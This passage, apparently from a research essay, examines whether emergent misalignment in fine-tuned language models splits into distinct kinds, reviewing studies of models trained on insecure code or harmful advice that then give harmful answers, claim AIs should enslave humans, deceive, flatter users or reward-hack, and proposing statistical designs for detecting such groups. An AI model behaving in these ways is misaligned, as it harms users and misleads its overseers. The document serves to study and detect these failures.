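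Haslam and colleagues identified some traits for which different research groups had found a taxon using the index and most findings agreed. Biological sex met this standard, which is reassuring about the method. So did alcohol use disorder, problem gambling, intermittent explosive disorder, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. The standard wasn't high, since the findings on pedophilia favoured a taxon by only four to three and most of the others had been replicated just once. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* reports ambiguous taxometric results in its sample of children with autism or ADHD.

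Several of the surviving categories involve addiction or something like it. Haslam and colleagues speculate that such categories come from distinct paths of learning, in which a behaviour strengthens the motive for repeating it, rather than from a single biological cause. This would be a threshold in the system, much like a positive $b$ in the equation above. The same sort of process could operate in a neural network during training, though this explanation is still a guess even for gambling.

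The 317 index values have two peaks, one on each side of the ambiguous band. The index may partly produce these peaks, because it is a ratio that measures relative fit and researchers designed it to separate categorical from dimensional structures. The peaks therefore don't by themselves show that psychological traits come in those two kinds. The ambiguous band contains 7.6% of the findings, compared with the 10% that an even spread over the whole scale would have put there.

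None of these proportions is a base rate for neural networks. People differ for thousands of genetic and environmental reasons that mostly add up, whereas runs of one training recipe differ only in their seed, and a few of the small networks trained on parentheses reached clearly separate outcomes. The history of schizotypy research is still relevant to networks, because 29 findings of a taxon came from methods that included no check of what a single dimension would look like in the same data.

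## Do misaligned dispositions split across runs and appear suddenly?

Small networks trained on grammar can learn opposite rules, and some switch rules late in training. Misaligned language models are harder to study this way because they are far larger and researchers rarely train more than a few from the same recipe. Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which researchers can produce on purpose.

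The name comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to questions unrelated to programming also included harmful advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. Models showed no such change when they were trained on secure answers to the same requests, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

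### What ten runs can show

The insecure GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley and colleagues trained ten insecure models with different seeds and plotted their combined results with error bars. They also report that every fine-tuned model sometimes acted aligned, so the 20% doesn't come from two runs that always gave misaligned answers and eight that never did.

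Less extreme splits are still possible. If five runs give misaligned answers 10% of the time and five do so 30% of the time, the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 points. Ten runs spread evenly from 4% to 36% have the same average and almost the same standard deviation, so an average and an error bar aren't enough to tell two groups from an even spread.

A small sample can also miss a weak tendency. One of the insecure models, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when the prompt used a code template. A reader of the researchers' online post tried eight such prompts and got no misaligned answers. If each prompt had a 7% chance of producing one, eight prompts would produce none 56% of the time ($0.93^8$). One of the researchers recommended about a hundred samples per question.

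### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code. Each model then wrote three completions for each of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

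Their measure is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, so a positive number means that the insecure model was more misaligned. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if this difference was statistically significant. That means that its p-value, the probability of getting so large a difference by chance if the true averages were equal, was below 0.05. The results for the six most informative models were:

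| Model | First seed | Second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
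| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither |

Two models were therefore misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. Schreiber and Goldstein count six unaffected models in their text and seven in their summary table. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect (+0.07) but has a result for only one seed. The other six showed no effect with either seed.

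These counts are for models fine-tuned on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned on the same test. The medical data resemble the test sentences more closely than the code does, since many of those sentences concern harm and safety. Still, a model that seems unaffected by one narrow fine-tune can become misaligned after another.

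### Categories made by a significance cutoff

The three models with one affected seed may not show that emergent misalignment takes hold in some runs and not in others, because the cutoff can separate seeds with nearly equal scores. Llama-3.1-70B's first seed missed the cutoff by 0.001, so its score of +0.99 counts as no misalignment, while Qwen3-30B-Base's +1.00 and Qwen3-235B's +1.02 count as misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's +1.34 also counts as no misalignment, though it is larger than either of Qwen3-235B's scores.

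A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the precision of the measurement. A p-value of 0.051 corresponds to a difference of about 1.95 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. Llama-3.1-70B's first score therefore has a standard error of about 0.51 and is compatible with a true difference anywhere from roughly 0 to 2.

To claim that two seeds differ, one has to test the difference between them. For Llama-3.1-70B, that difference is 2.06 − 0.99 = 1.07. If the second score is about as precise as the first, the standard error of the difference is

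$$\sqrt{0.51^2+0.51^2}\approx 0.72,$$

so the two seeds are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, which is not significant. The same calculation gives about 0.7 standard errors for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and about 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base. None of the three models gives strong evidence that its two seeds came out differently.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a better candidate, although Schreiber and Goldstein classify it as unaffected. The insecure model was slightly worse than the secure one with the first seed and slightly better with the second, and the two results are about 2.8 standard errors apart. This is suggestive at most, because an occasional large gap is expected among eleven models. Each score also compares one insecure run with one secure run, so an unusual secure run could have caused the reversal.

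A model can also miss the cutoff for misalignment because its score was measured imprecisely. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first score has an implied standard error of about 1.06. With 720 completions from each model and a scale from 0 to 10, the largest possible standard error is about 0.26. The comparison therefore probably used far fewer completions, perhaps because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded those labelled as code. If so, a model that often responds with code would be less likely to count as misaligned, because fewer of its completions would be scored.

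Schreiber and Goldstein checked their classification by using the share of completions that scored below 3 instead of the average score. None of the 23 results changed, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters, but both versions turn a continuous quantity into a yes or no at p = 0.05. After correcting for the number of combinations tested, the seven positive results fell to six by the first measure and five by the second.

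None of the 23 differences falls between +0.35 and +0.99, but this gap is weak evidence of two distinct groups. The scores come from different models, and the list has wider gaps, such as the one between +3.06 and +4.42. Only Qwen3-30B-Base has a seed on each side of the first gap, and two seeds can't show whether a recipe produces two groups.

The choice of judge also affects the distribution of scores. Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 completions. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of them either 0 or 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%. A histogram of GPT-4.1-mini's scores would have much taller peaks at the two ends.

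### The last safe checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein also examined when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. For each of the seven affected runs, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one, which they call the safe step. It ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, with an average of 21.

They describe the onset as late, which is true relative to the task, since by the last safe step the models had on average gone through 93% of their eventual change in writing insecure code. It is less true relative to the length of the run, because both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs passed their last safe step a fifth of the way through training. After medical fine-tuning, the last safe step was never later than step 4, and one model had no safe checkpoint.

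The safe step depends on the same significance cutoff, so it doesn't necessarily mark an event in training. Suppose the true difference between the insecure and secure models grows steadily from 0 to 2 points over 40 steps. If the standard error is 0.5, the difference becomes significant at about step 20. With four times as many completions from the same models, the standard error would be 0.25 and the apparent onset would move to about step 10.

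Schreiber and Goldstein plot the whole curve for one DeepSeek-V3.1 run. The difference stays near zero until step 8 and then grows sharply, which is better evidence of a fast change than a safe step alone. But as in the logistic checkpoint example, a single tendency could change this fast and still pass through every intermediate level.

A test with hostile instructions suggests that some checkpoints were less safe than they seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein gave several models system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) telling them to be malicious or evil or to write insecure code. Under these prompts, 43–48% of completions from an early-stopped Qwen3-235B model were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the model trained on secure code. The early-stopped model apparently already had much of the disposition, which ordinary prompts didn't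 reveal. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 model was closer to its secure-code counterpart. Under the "evil" prompt, 45% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure-code model and 74% for the fully trained one.

Truthfulness often changed at a different time from alignment. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, some runs got worse only after they had learned to write insecure code, and others got worse almost from the start. Two models showed both patterns, depending on the seed. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's last safe step for truthfulness was step 20, and by then it had finished learning the task. With the other, it was step 3, when the model had made 6% of its progress on the task. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar contrast. However, these comparisons use only two seeds per model and depend on the same cutoff. Schreiber and Goldstein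 treat the two patterns as ends of a spectrum.

### A sharp turn in a small adapter

A stronger claim about suddenness concerns the weights. Many of these studies use LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In the simplest case, a rank-1 adapter, the addition to a weight matrix $W$ consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$. For an input $x$, the layer computes

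$$Wx+\alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and $b$ determines the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. With so few trained numbers, researchers can follow the whole path of the adapter during training.

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that such an adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that it passed through a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe their measure of this transition and apply it to new runs. If $v_t$ is one of the adapter's vectors at step $t$, the measure is

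$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

If an adapter moves in a straight line, $c_t$ is −1, because its earlier and later positions lie in opposite directions from the present one. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a full reversal gives +1. A sudden rise in $c_t$ therefore means the path has bent.

A bend can appear without a change of strategy. If the adapter reaches a flat region where random batches push it around, successive movements become nearly unrelated, and $c_t$ also rises to about 0. The measure ignores the length of the movements, so Rao and colleagues discard the smallest ones as noise. Even a real turn would be evidence about only one training run. It wouldn't show that models partway through the turn are unstable, or that runs with other seeds remain at the stage before it.

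Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. $c_t$ spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't recur when they misaligned the model again. In the later phases, $c_t$ rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

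This weakens the case that the bend is a general sign of onset, though it doesn't refute Turner and colleagues' observation. Rao and colleagues used a single base model. They also seem to compare the spike in a rank-1 adapter with the misalignment rates of a model with a much larger adapter, and the two might well change at different times.

Rao and colleagues also found an apparent effect of training history that disappeared when they made answer lengths similar. After the phase of safe advice, a second round of risky advice no longer misaligned the model. This looks like path dependence, one of the better signs of two stable outcomes, but the safe answers in the data were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the two sets had similar lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

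Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) divided the change in a model's answers during fine-tuning into parts, such as style, persona and alignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in this study and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. If so, an abrupt change in a model's answers as a whole may mostly be a change in style.

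### Misalignment and training loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss instead of training time. In most of their combinations of model and data, misalignment rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss as the loss fell. With $m$ for misalignment and $L$ for loss, that means

$$m\approx c-k\ln L,$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. Each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment. There were some fluctuations, and in some cases the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, but this is the sort of relationship one would expect if misalignment came in degrees.

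A logarithmic relationship could also explain part of the late onset. Suppose that the loss falls from 1 to 0.05. Only 22% of the rise in misalignment then comes in the first half of that fall, while 36% comes in the last tenth. A model can therefore seem to master its task first and become misaligned afterwards, even though misalignment rises continuously as the loss falls. Schreiber and Goldstein measured task progress by the security of the code, not by the loss, so this explanation may not apply exactly to their results.

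Zhang and colleagues then looked for a different kind of solution, one that learns the narrow task without the broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate again. Larger steps might carry a model from one basin to another. For every pair of runs, they asked whether one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and they recorded the largest such advantage:

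$$\max_{A,B}\;\{\,s_A-s_B \;:\; L_A<L_B,\; s_A>s_B\,\}.$$

A run that had found the narrow solution would have learned the financial data at least as well as the others while scoring higher on alignment. If the scores are noisy, some pair of runs will show such an advantage by chance, but it should shrink as the number of test answers grows. The advantage did shrink, roughly following a power law, and Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful alternative solution.

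This is evidence against a split among those runs, but only for one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs might have ended in different basins that all produce misalignment. Misalignment that rises smoothly as the loss falls could still rise quickly during training if the loss drops quickly.

### The general solution and the narrow one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained a model to behave harmfully in one domain without becoming generally misaligned, but they had to add a loss term that penalizes KL divergence between models' predictions. The generally misaligned solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood perturbations better.

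This resembles the choice between the linear and hierarchical grammar rules, except that ordinary grammar runs could end with either rule. Soligo and colleagues needed an extra penalty to get the narrow solution, which suggests that training strongly favors the broad one, at least for their datasets. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed no clear broad misalignment, even without that penalty. But those outcomes differ mostly between models, not between seeds of one model.

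### Is there one direction of misalignment?

If misaligned models form a single kind, we might expect them to share some internal feature. A common way to look for one is to subtract a model's average internal activity over aligned answers from its average over misaligned answers, which gives a direction in the space of possible activity. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same direction, and used this direction to control misaligned behaviour.

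Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also found shared parts, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 attention heads in each model by how far each head moved the original model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five had been drawn at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001.

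They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, though the tests used only nine prompts and some misalignment remained. All three models started from the same weights, so it is not very surprising that they have parts in common. Haseeb and Tahir note that they haven't shown the same heads recur in other architectures or with other training seeds.

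The three datasets also share a format in which a user asks for advice and gets a harmful answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the common direction extends to other formats. They measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the average similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

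Format seems to account for part of this. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code without changing its content, and the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original one in Qwen2.5-32B. Changing the format of the medical, code and aesthetic-preference datasets also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The shared direction may therefore be specific to models trained to give bad advice in conversation.

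Even if all misaligned models shared a direction, that wouldn't show that they form a taxon. Models can fall anywhere along a direction, as they would if misalignment were a dimension. To form two taxa, models would also have to cluster around two points along it, for some reason other than the researchers' choice of training data.

### Misalignment within a single model

Li and colleagues also studied how misalignment varies across 822 real user prompts that could receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

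That correlation is probably much stronger than for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also reported the result from the best layer, though they found the pattern in many layers. They found no such trend when they instructed a model to act out an evil persona. Fine-tuning seems to spread harmful behaviour from the training data instead of switching the whole model to a new character.

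A model's overall misalignment rate depends partly on which questions it is asked. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the insecure model's alignment score was 32 points below the secure model's on a question about what it would wish for, but only 2 points below on a complaint about a husband.

This evidence counts against the idea that a fine-tuned model is either evil or not, which is the version of the claim that would make a detector easiest to build. The seeds could still fall into two groups, one where each model has a steep gradient across prompts and one where each has a shallow gradient.

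### Equal rates and different behaviour

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous advice. Their benchmark, EMERGE, contains 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models, and measured each behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

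Because some behaviours were already common, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A rise in deception from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, as does a rise in discrimination from 0% to 50%.

The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight original questions correlated strongly with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84), but it was much less reliable in showing which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Across all eight models, training on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18.

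These results fit a general dimension of misalignment, with much variation around it, better than they fit a single uniform kind. Differing profiles don't rule out a taxon in Ruscio's weaker sense, which allows its members to vary, but they would make those members harder to recognize. The average shifts of the eight base models don't suggest two groups either. They range from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with most of the others near 0.2.

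Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between misalignment and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 and consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested in EMERGE has 70 billion weights, so the two studies cover different size ranges. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their correlation depends heavily on a few very large models. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so EMERGE can't show whether the profiles would be stable from run to run.

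### Harmful models that identify as aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) shows the clearest division between misaligned models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets, then gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

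Models trained on financial, sports or medical advice chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time, while models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice never chose it. Yet all six gave many harmful answers. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten answers to each question, 87–93% were harmful in the first group, compared with 65%, 97% and 92% in the second. They call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas.

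The method exaggerates the gap between 0% and 96%, making it look like a difference in kind. Each result is the majority choice over ten tries, so a model that chose the misaligned description 80% of the time would have it as the majority choice about 97% of the time. When the models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted personas scored 0.28–0.41 and the original model 0.04, so the personas' self-reports had partly shifted. On Llama 3.1 70B, the two groups chose the misaligned description 76–95% and 1–14% of the time, a large gap but not an absolute one.

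The division also follows the training data exactly, and Weckauff and colleagues used the same seed for every run, so it shows that different datasets can produce different sorts of misaligned model, but not that one recipe can. They don't know which property of the data is responsible. One possibility is a difference in how researchers wrote the datasets, since the medical, financial and sports datasets come from one group and the other three from elsewhere. Haseeb and Tahir also found their shared heads on the medical, financial and sports datasets, which is another reason not to generalize their finding to all misaligned models.

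Harmful behaviour and self-description are both natural indicators of a misaligned disposition, but here they diverge. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar mismatch between truthfulness and alignment, with only 5 of the 15 affected runs deteriorating on both. Indicators that don't occur together are poor evidence for a single taxon, though several smaller ones could still exist.

Misaligned models may also become worse at playing any consistent role. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data chose extreme ratings more often when they answered questionnaires in character, and that their answers to the same question varied more. If a model favours the ends of a rating scale, that alone can give its answers two peaks.

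### Reinforcement learning

Most of these models learned by imitating example answers. Domingues and colleagues note that emergent misalignment can also follow reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Such training can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

Reinforcement learning may be a better place to look for two kinds of outcome, because the model's own behaviour supplies its training data. A run that happens to find a way to cheat is rewarded for it and cheats more often, but training can't reinforce cheating in a run that never tries it. If half the seeds found the cheat in time, half the finished models might cheat almost always and the rest almost never. The threshold would then be in training itself, not only in the measurement. However, a run that hadn't yet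 found the cheat might do so with longer training, and the two groups would then again be early and late learners of the same behaviour.

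## How many runs and measurements would a real test need?

If half the runs of a training recipe learned to cheat, ten runs would almost certainly include some that cheat and some that don't. But if only one run in fifty learned to, there would be an 82% chance that none of the ten cheated. A study of whether misaligned models come in kinds therefore needs many runs, and collecting more answers from a few runs can't replace them.

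### What counts as one case

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model with two seeds and collects 2,000 answers from each resulting model. The 4,000 answers measure each model's misalignment rate precisely, but they come from only two training runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating such answers as 4,000 independent cases. It recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new random conditions, which for training runs is the seed.

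A formula from survey sampling, the design effect, gives the cost of this dependence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states it as

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(n-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same run. If the average misalignment rate is 20% and runs differ from it by a standard deviation of about 9 points, $\rho$ is about 0.05. The design effect is then about 101, so the 4,000 answers estimate the recipe's average rate about as well as 40 independent answers would. Doubling the number of answers from each run would hardly change that.

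*GYROval* also cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for such dependence. With panels of 11–20 models, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time.

The right unit to count depends on the question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats 195 measurements as 75 units, one per prompt, because answers to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. This is sensible for testing whether a model's behaviour extends to new prompts, but the 75 prompts can't be counted as 75 models to test whether the behaviour extends to other models.

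Checkpoints don't add cases either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each seed's run as one case and treats its checkpoints, and any further training from them, as repeated measurements. By that standard, the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run are one case. Twenty copies retrained from one halfway checkpoint can show what may happen from that point, but a halfway checkpoint from another seed might behave differently.

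A few seeds can show that results vary, but not how they vary. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three seeds of a method that trains a model on the answers it gives most often. On the same 175 problems, the first seed gained 20 correct answers and lost 11, another gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. The researchers chose to report the spread rather than pool the seeds.

Training two seeds of each of many recipes and combining the differences between seeds into one estimate of noise works if every recipe varies by about the same amount. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) acknowledges that two seeds per recipe can't establish this. A recipe whose runs split into two groups would vary more than the others, and if the split were even, both seeds would land in the same group half the time.

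### The chance of missing a group

If a share $p$ of runs belongs to a group, the probability that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this to groups of different sizes, including 1 in 48, the share suggested by the one BERT model that was an outlier on grammatical judgements.

| Share of runs in the group | Chance that two runs both miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one member | Runs that contain 50 members on average |
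|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 5 | 100 |
| 1 in 4 | 56% | 11 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 29 | 500 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 48 | 96% | 143 | 2,400 |

By the same formula, if two seeds both seem aligned, a misaligned group could still make up as much as 78% of runs, because two runs would miss a group of that size 5% of the time. If ten seeds all seem aligned, the limit falls to 26%.

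These figures are for finding one member of the group and recognizing it as a member. If the groups overlap, a single member looks like an unusual model from the main group, so the researcher needs enough members to study how their scores correlate.

### Published minimums for a taxometric study

Ruscio and Wang list what the data should look like before anyone runs a taxometric analysis:

| Feature of the data | Recommendation |
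|---|---|
| Total cases | At least 300 |
| Cases in the suspected taxon | At least 50, and at least 10% of the total |
| Indicators | At least two, each with at least four ordered values |
| Difference between the groups on each indicator | At least 1.25 standard deviations |
| Correlation between indicators within each group | No more than 0.30 |

MAXCOV needs a third indicator. The total of 300 can be too few when one group is small, since 10% of 300 is only 30 cases. If a group makes up a tenth of runs, 500 runs will yield 50 members on average, and about 620 will give a 95% chance of at least 50.

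The limits aren't rigid, and Ruscio and Wang note that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. For instance, *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports a suspected taxon of only 8.1% of the sample, but that was 313 people. In the hundred BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, the two groups differ by about 2 standard deviations on lexical overlap, which is ample. The smaller group is a larger share of the sample, at 12%, but that is only 12 models.

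The test requires a large difference between groups, but that difference shouldn't count as evidence for a taxon. Even if a single bell curve is cut in half, the means of the two halves differ by about 2.6 times the standard deviation within each half.

More answers per run do help here, up to a point. Suppose two kinds of model give harmful answers 10% and 30% of the time on average, and true rates vary within each kind by a standard deviation of 5 points. The two averages are 4 standard deviations apart. If the researcher estimates each model's rate from 20 independent answers, sampling noise reduces the separation to 2 standard deviations. With 100 answers it is 3.2, and with 1,000 it is 3.9. Beyond about a hundred answers per indicator, the money is better spent on new seeds.

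Even a careful study may be inconclusive. *Persistently ambiguous*, a taxometric study of suicidal thoughts, had to drop two of the five items on one scale because they separated cases too weakly, and its results remained ambiguous.

### Has anyone done this with AI models?

No one seems to have published a taxometric or latent-class study whose cases are AI models. (Latent-class analysis looks for groups within which the indicators are unrelated.) The closest study is *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026), but its cases are fictional people described by an AI system.

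It illustrates a limit that would apply to networks too. Its five yes-or-no indicators give 32 possible patterns, and so 31 independent proportions. A model with six classes has 35 unknowns, five probabilities for each class and five class sizes (the sixth follows from the others), so the data can't determine them. With three yes-or-no indicators, there are seven independent proportions, and a two-class model has seven unknowns. That model could fit almost any data, so it can't test whether there are two kinds.

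Some researchers have sorted AI models into types without testing whether the types exist. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) classifies nine language models partly by how often their moral verdicts change between languages, with a cutoff at the sample median. A median cutoff will put some models on each side as long as they differ at all. The paper calls its thresholds illustrative.

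### Keeping to one population

A study should first define its population, for example all possible fine-tuning seeds of one base model on one dataset, at a training step chosen in advance. Lubke and Miller (2014), in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, explain that whether a psychiatric condition looks categorical or dimensional can depend on the sample and on the symptoms measured. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as a failed run, because excluding runs after seeing their alignment scores could create a gap in the scores.

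Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, simulated what happens when researchers merge separately recruited samples. They generated a trait that followed a single bell curve and three noisy indicators of it. People in the top 1% received a diagnosis. The simulated researchers drew 1,000 people from the general population, then added 1,000 people with the diagnosis to get enough cases.

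These data contained no categories, but the median fit index across 1,000 repetitions was 0.88, strongly in favour of a taxon, and it never fell below 0.80. A different method, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clusters, also pointed to two groups. When the researchers drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median index was 0.47. Comparing the results with simulated data therefore did not protect against the error caused by merging samples.

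The same problem appears in published work. Toffalini and colleagues looked at 85 taxometric analyses of autism, ADHD and related conditions. They found categorical conclusions in 20 of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected merging of samples, but in only 8 of the other 54. The AI equivalent would be to train a few hundred ordinary models and then add models that other laboratories had released because they were misaligned.

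Mixing model families has a similar effect. In the EMERGE results, the average shift in deception was 0.641 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.005 for Qwen3.8-27B. For discrimination, the shifts were 0.698 and −0.001. Suppose that a researcher pools equal numbers of runs from both, and that the runs of each model differ only by unrelated noise. The covariance of the two behaviours is then

$$0.5\times0.5\times0.636\times0.699\approx0.11,$$

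which is what one would expect from a taxon, though all it reflects is which base model a run started from.

The difference may have little to do with values. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their adapters had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because they altered the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, as the other layers have a different design. Differences in training data can create false groups in the same way, if half the models learned from insecure code and half from bad medical advice.

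The simplest solution is to analyse each recipe separately and see whether the results agree. Subtracting each family's average before pooling is less safe. If a true taxon made up 20% of one family and 80% of another, subtraction would shift its members by different amounts in the two families and blur the boundary.

### Choosing indicators that can disagree

If every indicator is a written answer to a request for advice, scored by the same language model, a run with an odd writing style may get low scores on all of them. The indicators would then correlate within each kind, and taxometric methods handle such correlations badly.

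Haseeb and Tahir measured misalignment in two ways. They counted misaligned answers among eight replies to each of 168 prompts. They also used fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, to measure how much fine-tuning had raised the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. The second measure needs no judge to score new text, and it can detect a change in a model that never writes a harmful answer. However, the fixed answers came from their medical model, so a new study should take them from models outside its sample.

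A study could add a task in which the model acts, such as managing files under rules it could break, and use a program to check the result. A reasonable set of indicators would be free answers scored by one judge, the likelihoods the model assigns to fixed answers, actions scored by a program, and multiple-choice decisions. More questions of the same type would make one indicator more precise without adding another.

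Each run also needs separate measures of skill and coherence. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers from their misalignment rates, and fine-tuning lowered the coherence of Qwen3-8B by 26.5 points on average. If a few seeds badly damaged the model, those runs could form a group that looked like a misaligned taxon. Answer length is also worth recording, because unequal lengths produced the false sign of path dependence that Rao and colleagues found.

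Two of the published recommendations conflict. Toffalini and colleagues point out that if a trait is a dimension, indicators that separate high cases from low ones must also correlate with each other within each group. In their simulation, the correlation among undiagnosed people was about 0.60, twice the recommended limit. Dimensional data may therefore fail the requirements, and a researcher who analysed only data that passed would find too many taxa.

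### Recording scores and comparing them

The researcher should save continuous scores as well as rates, since a rate depends on the cutoff. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that misalignment rates changed when the cutoff varied between 50 and 90, though the difference between models before and after fine-tuning persisted.

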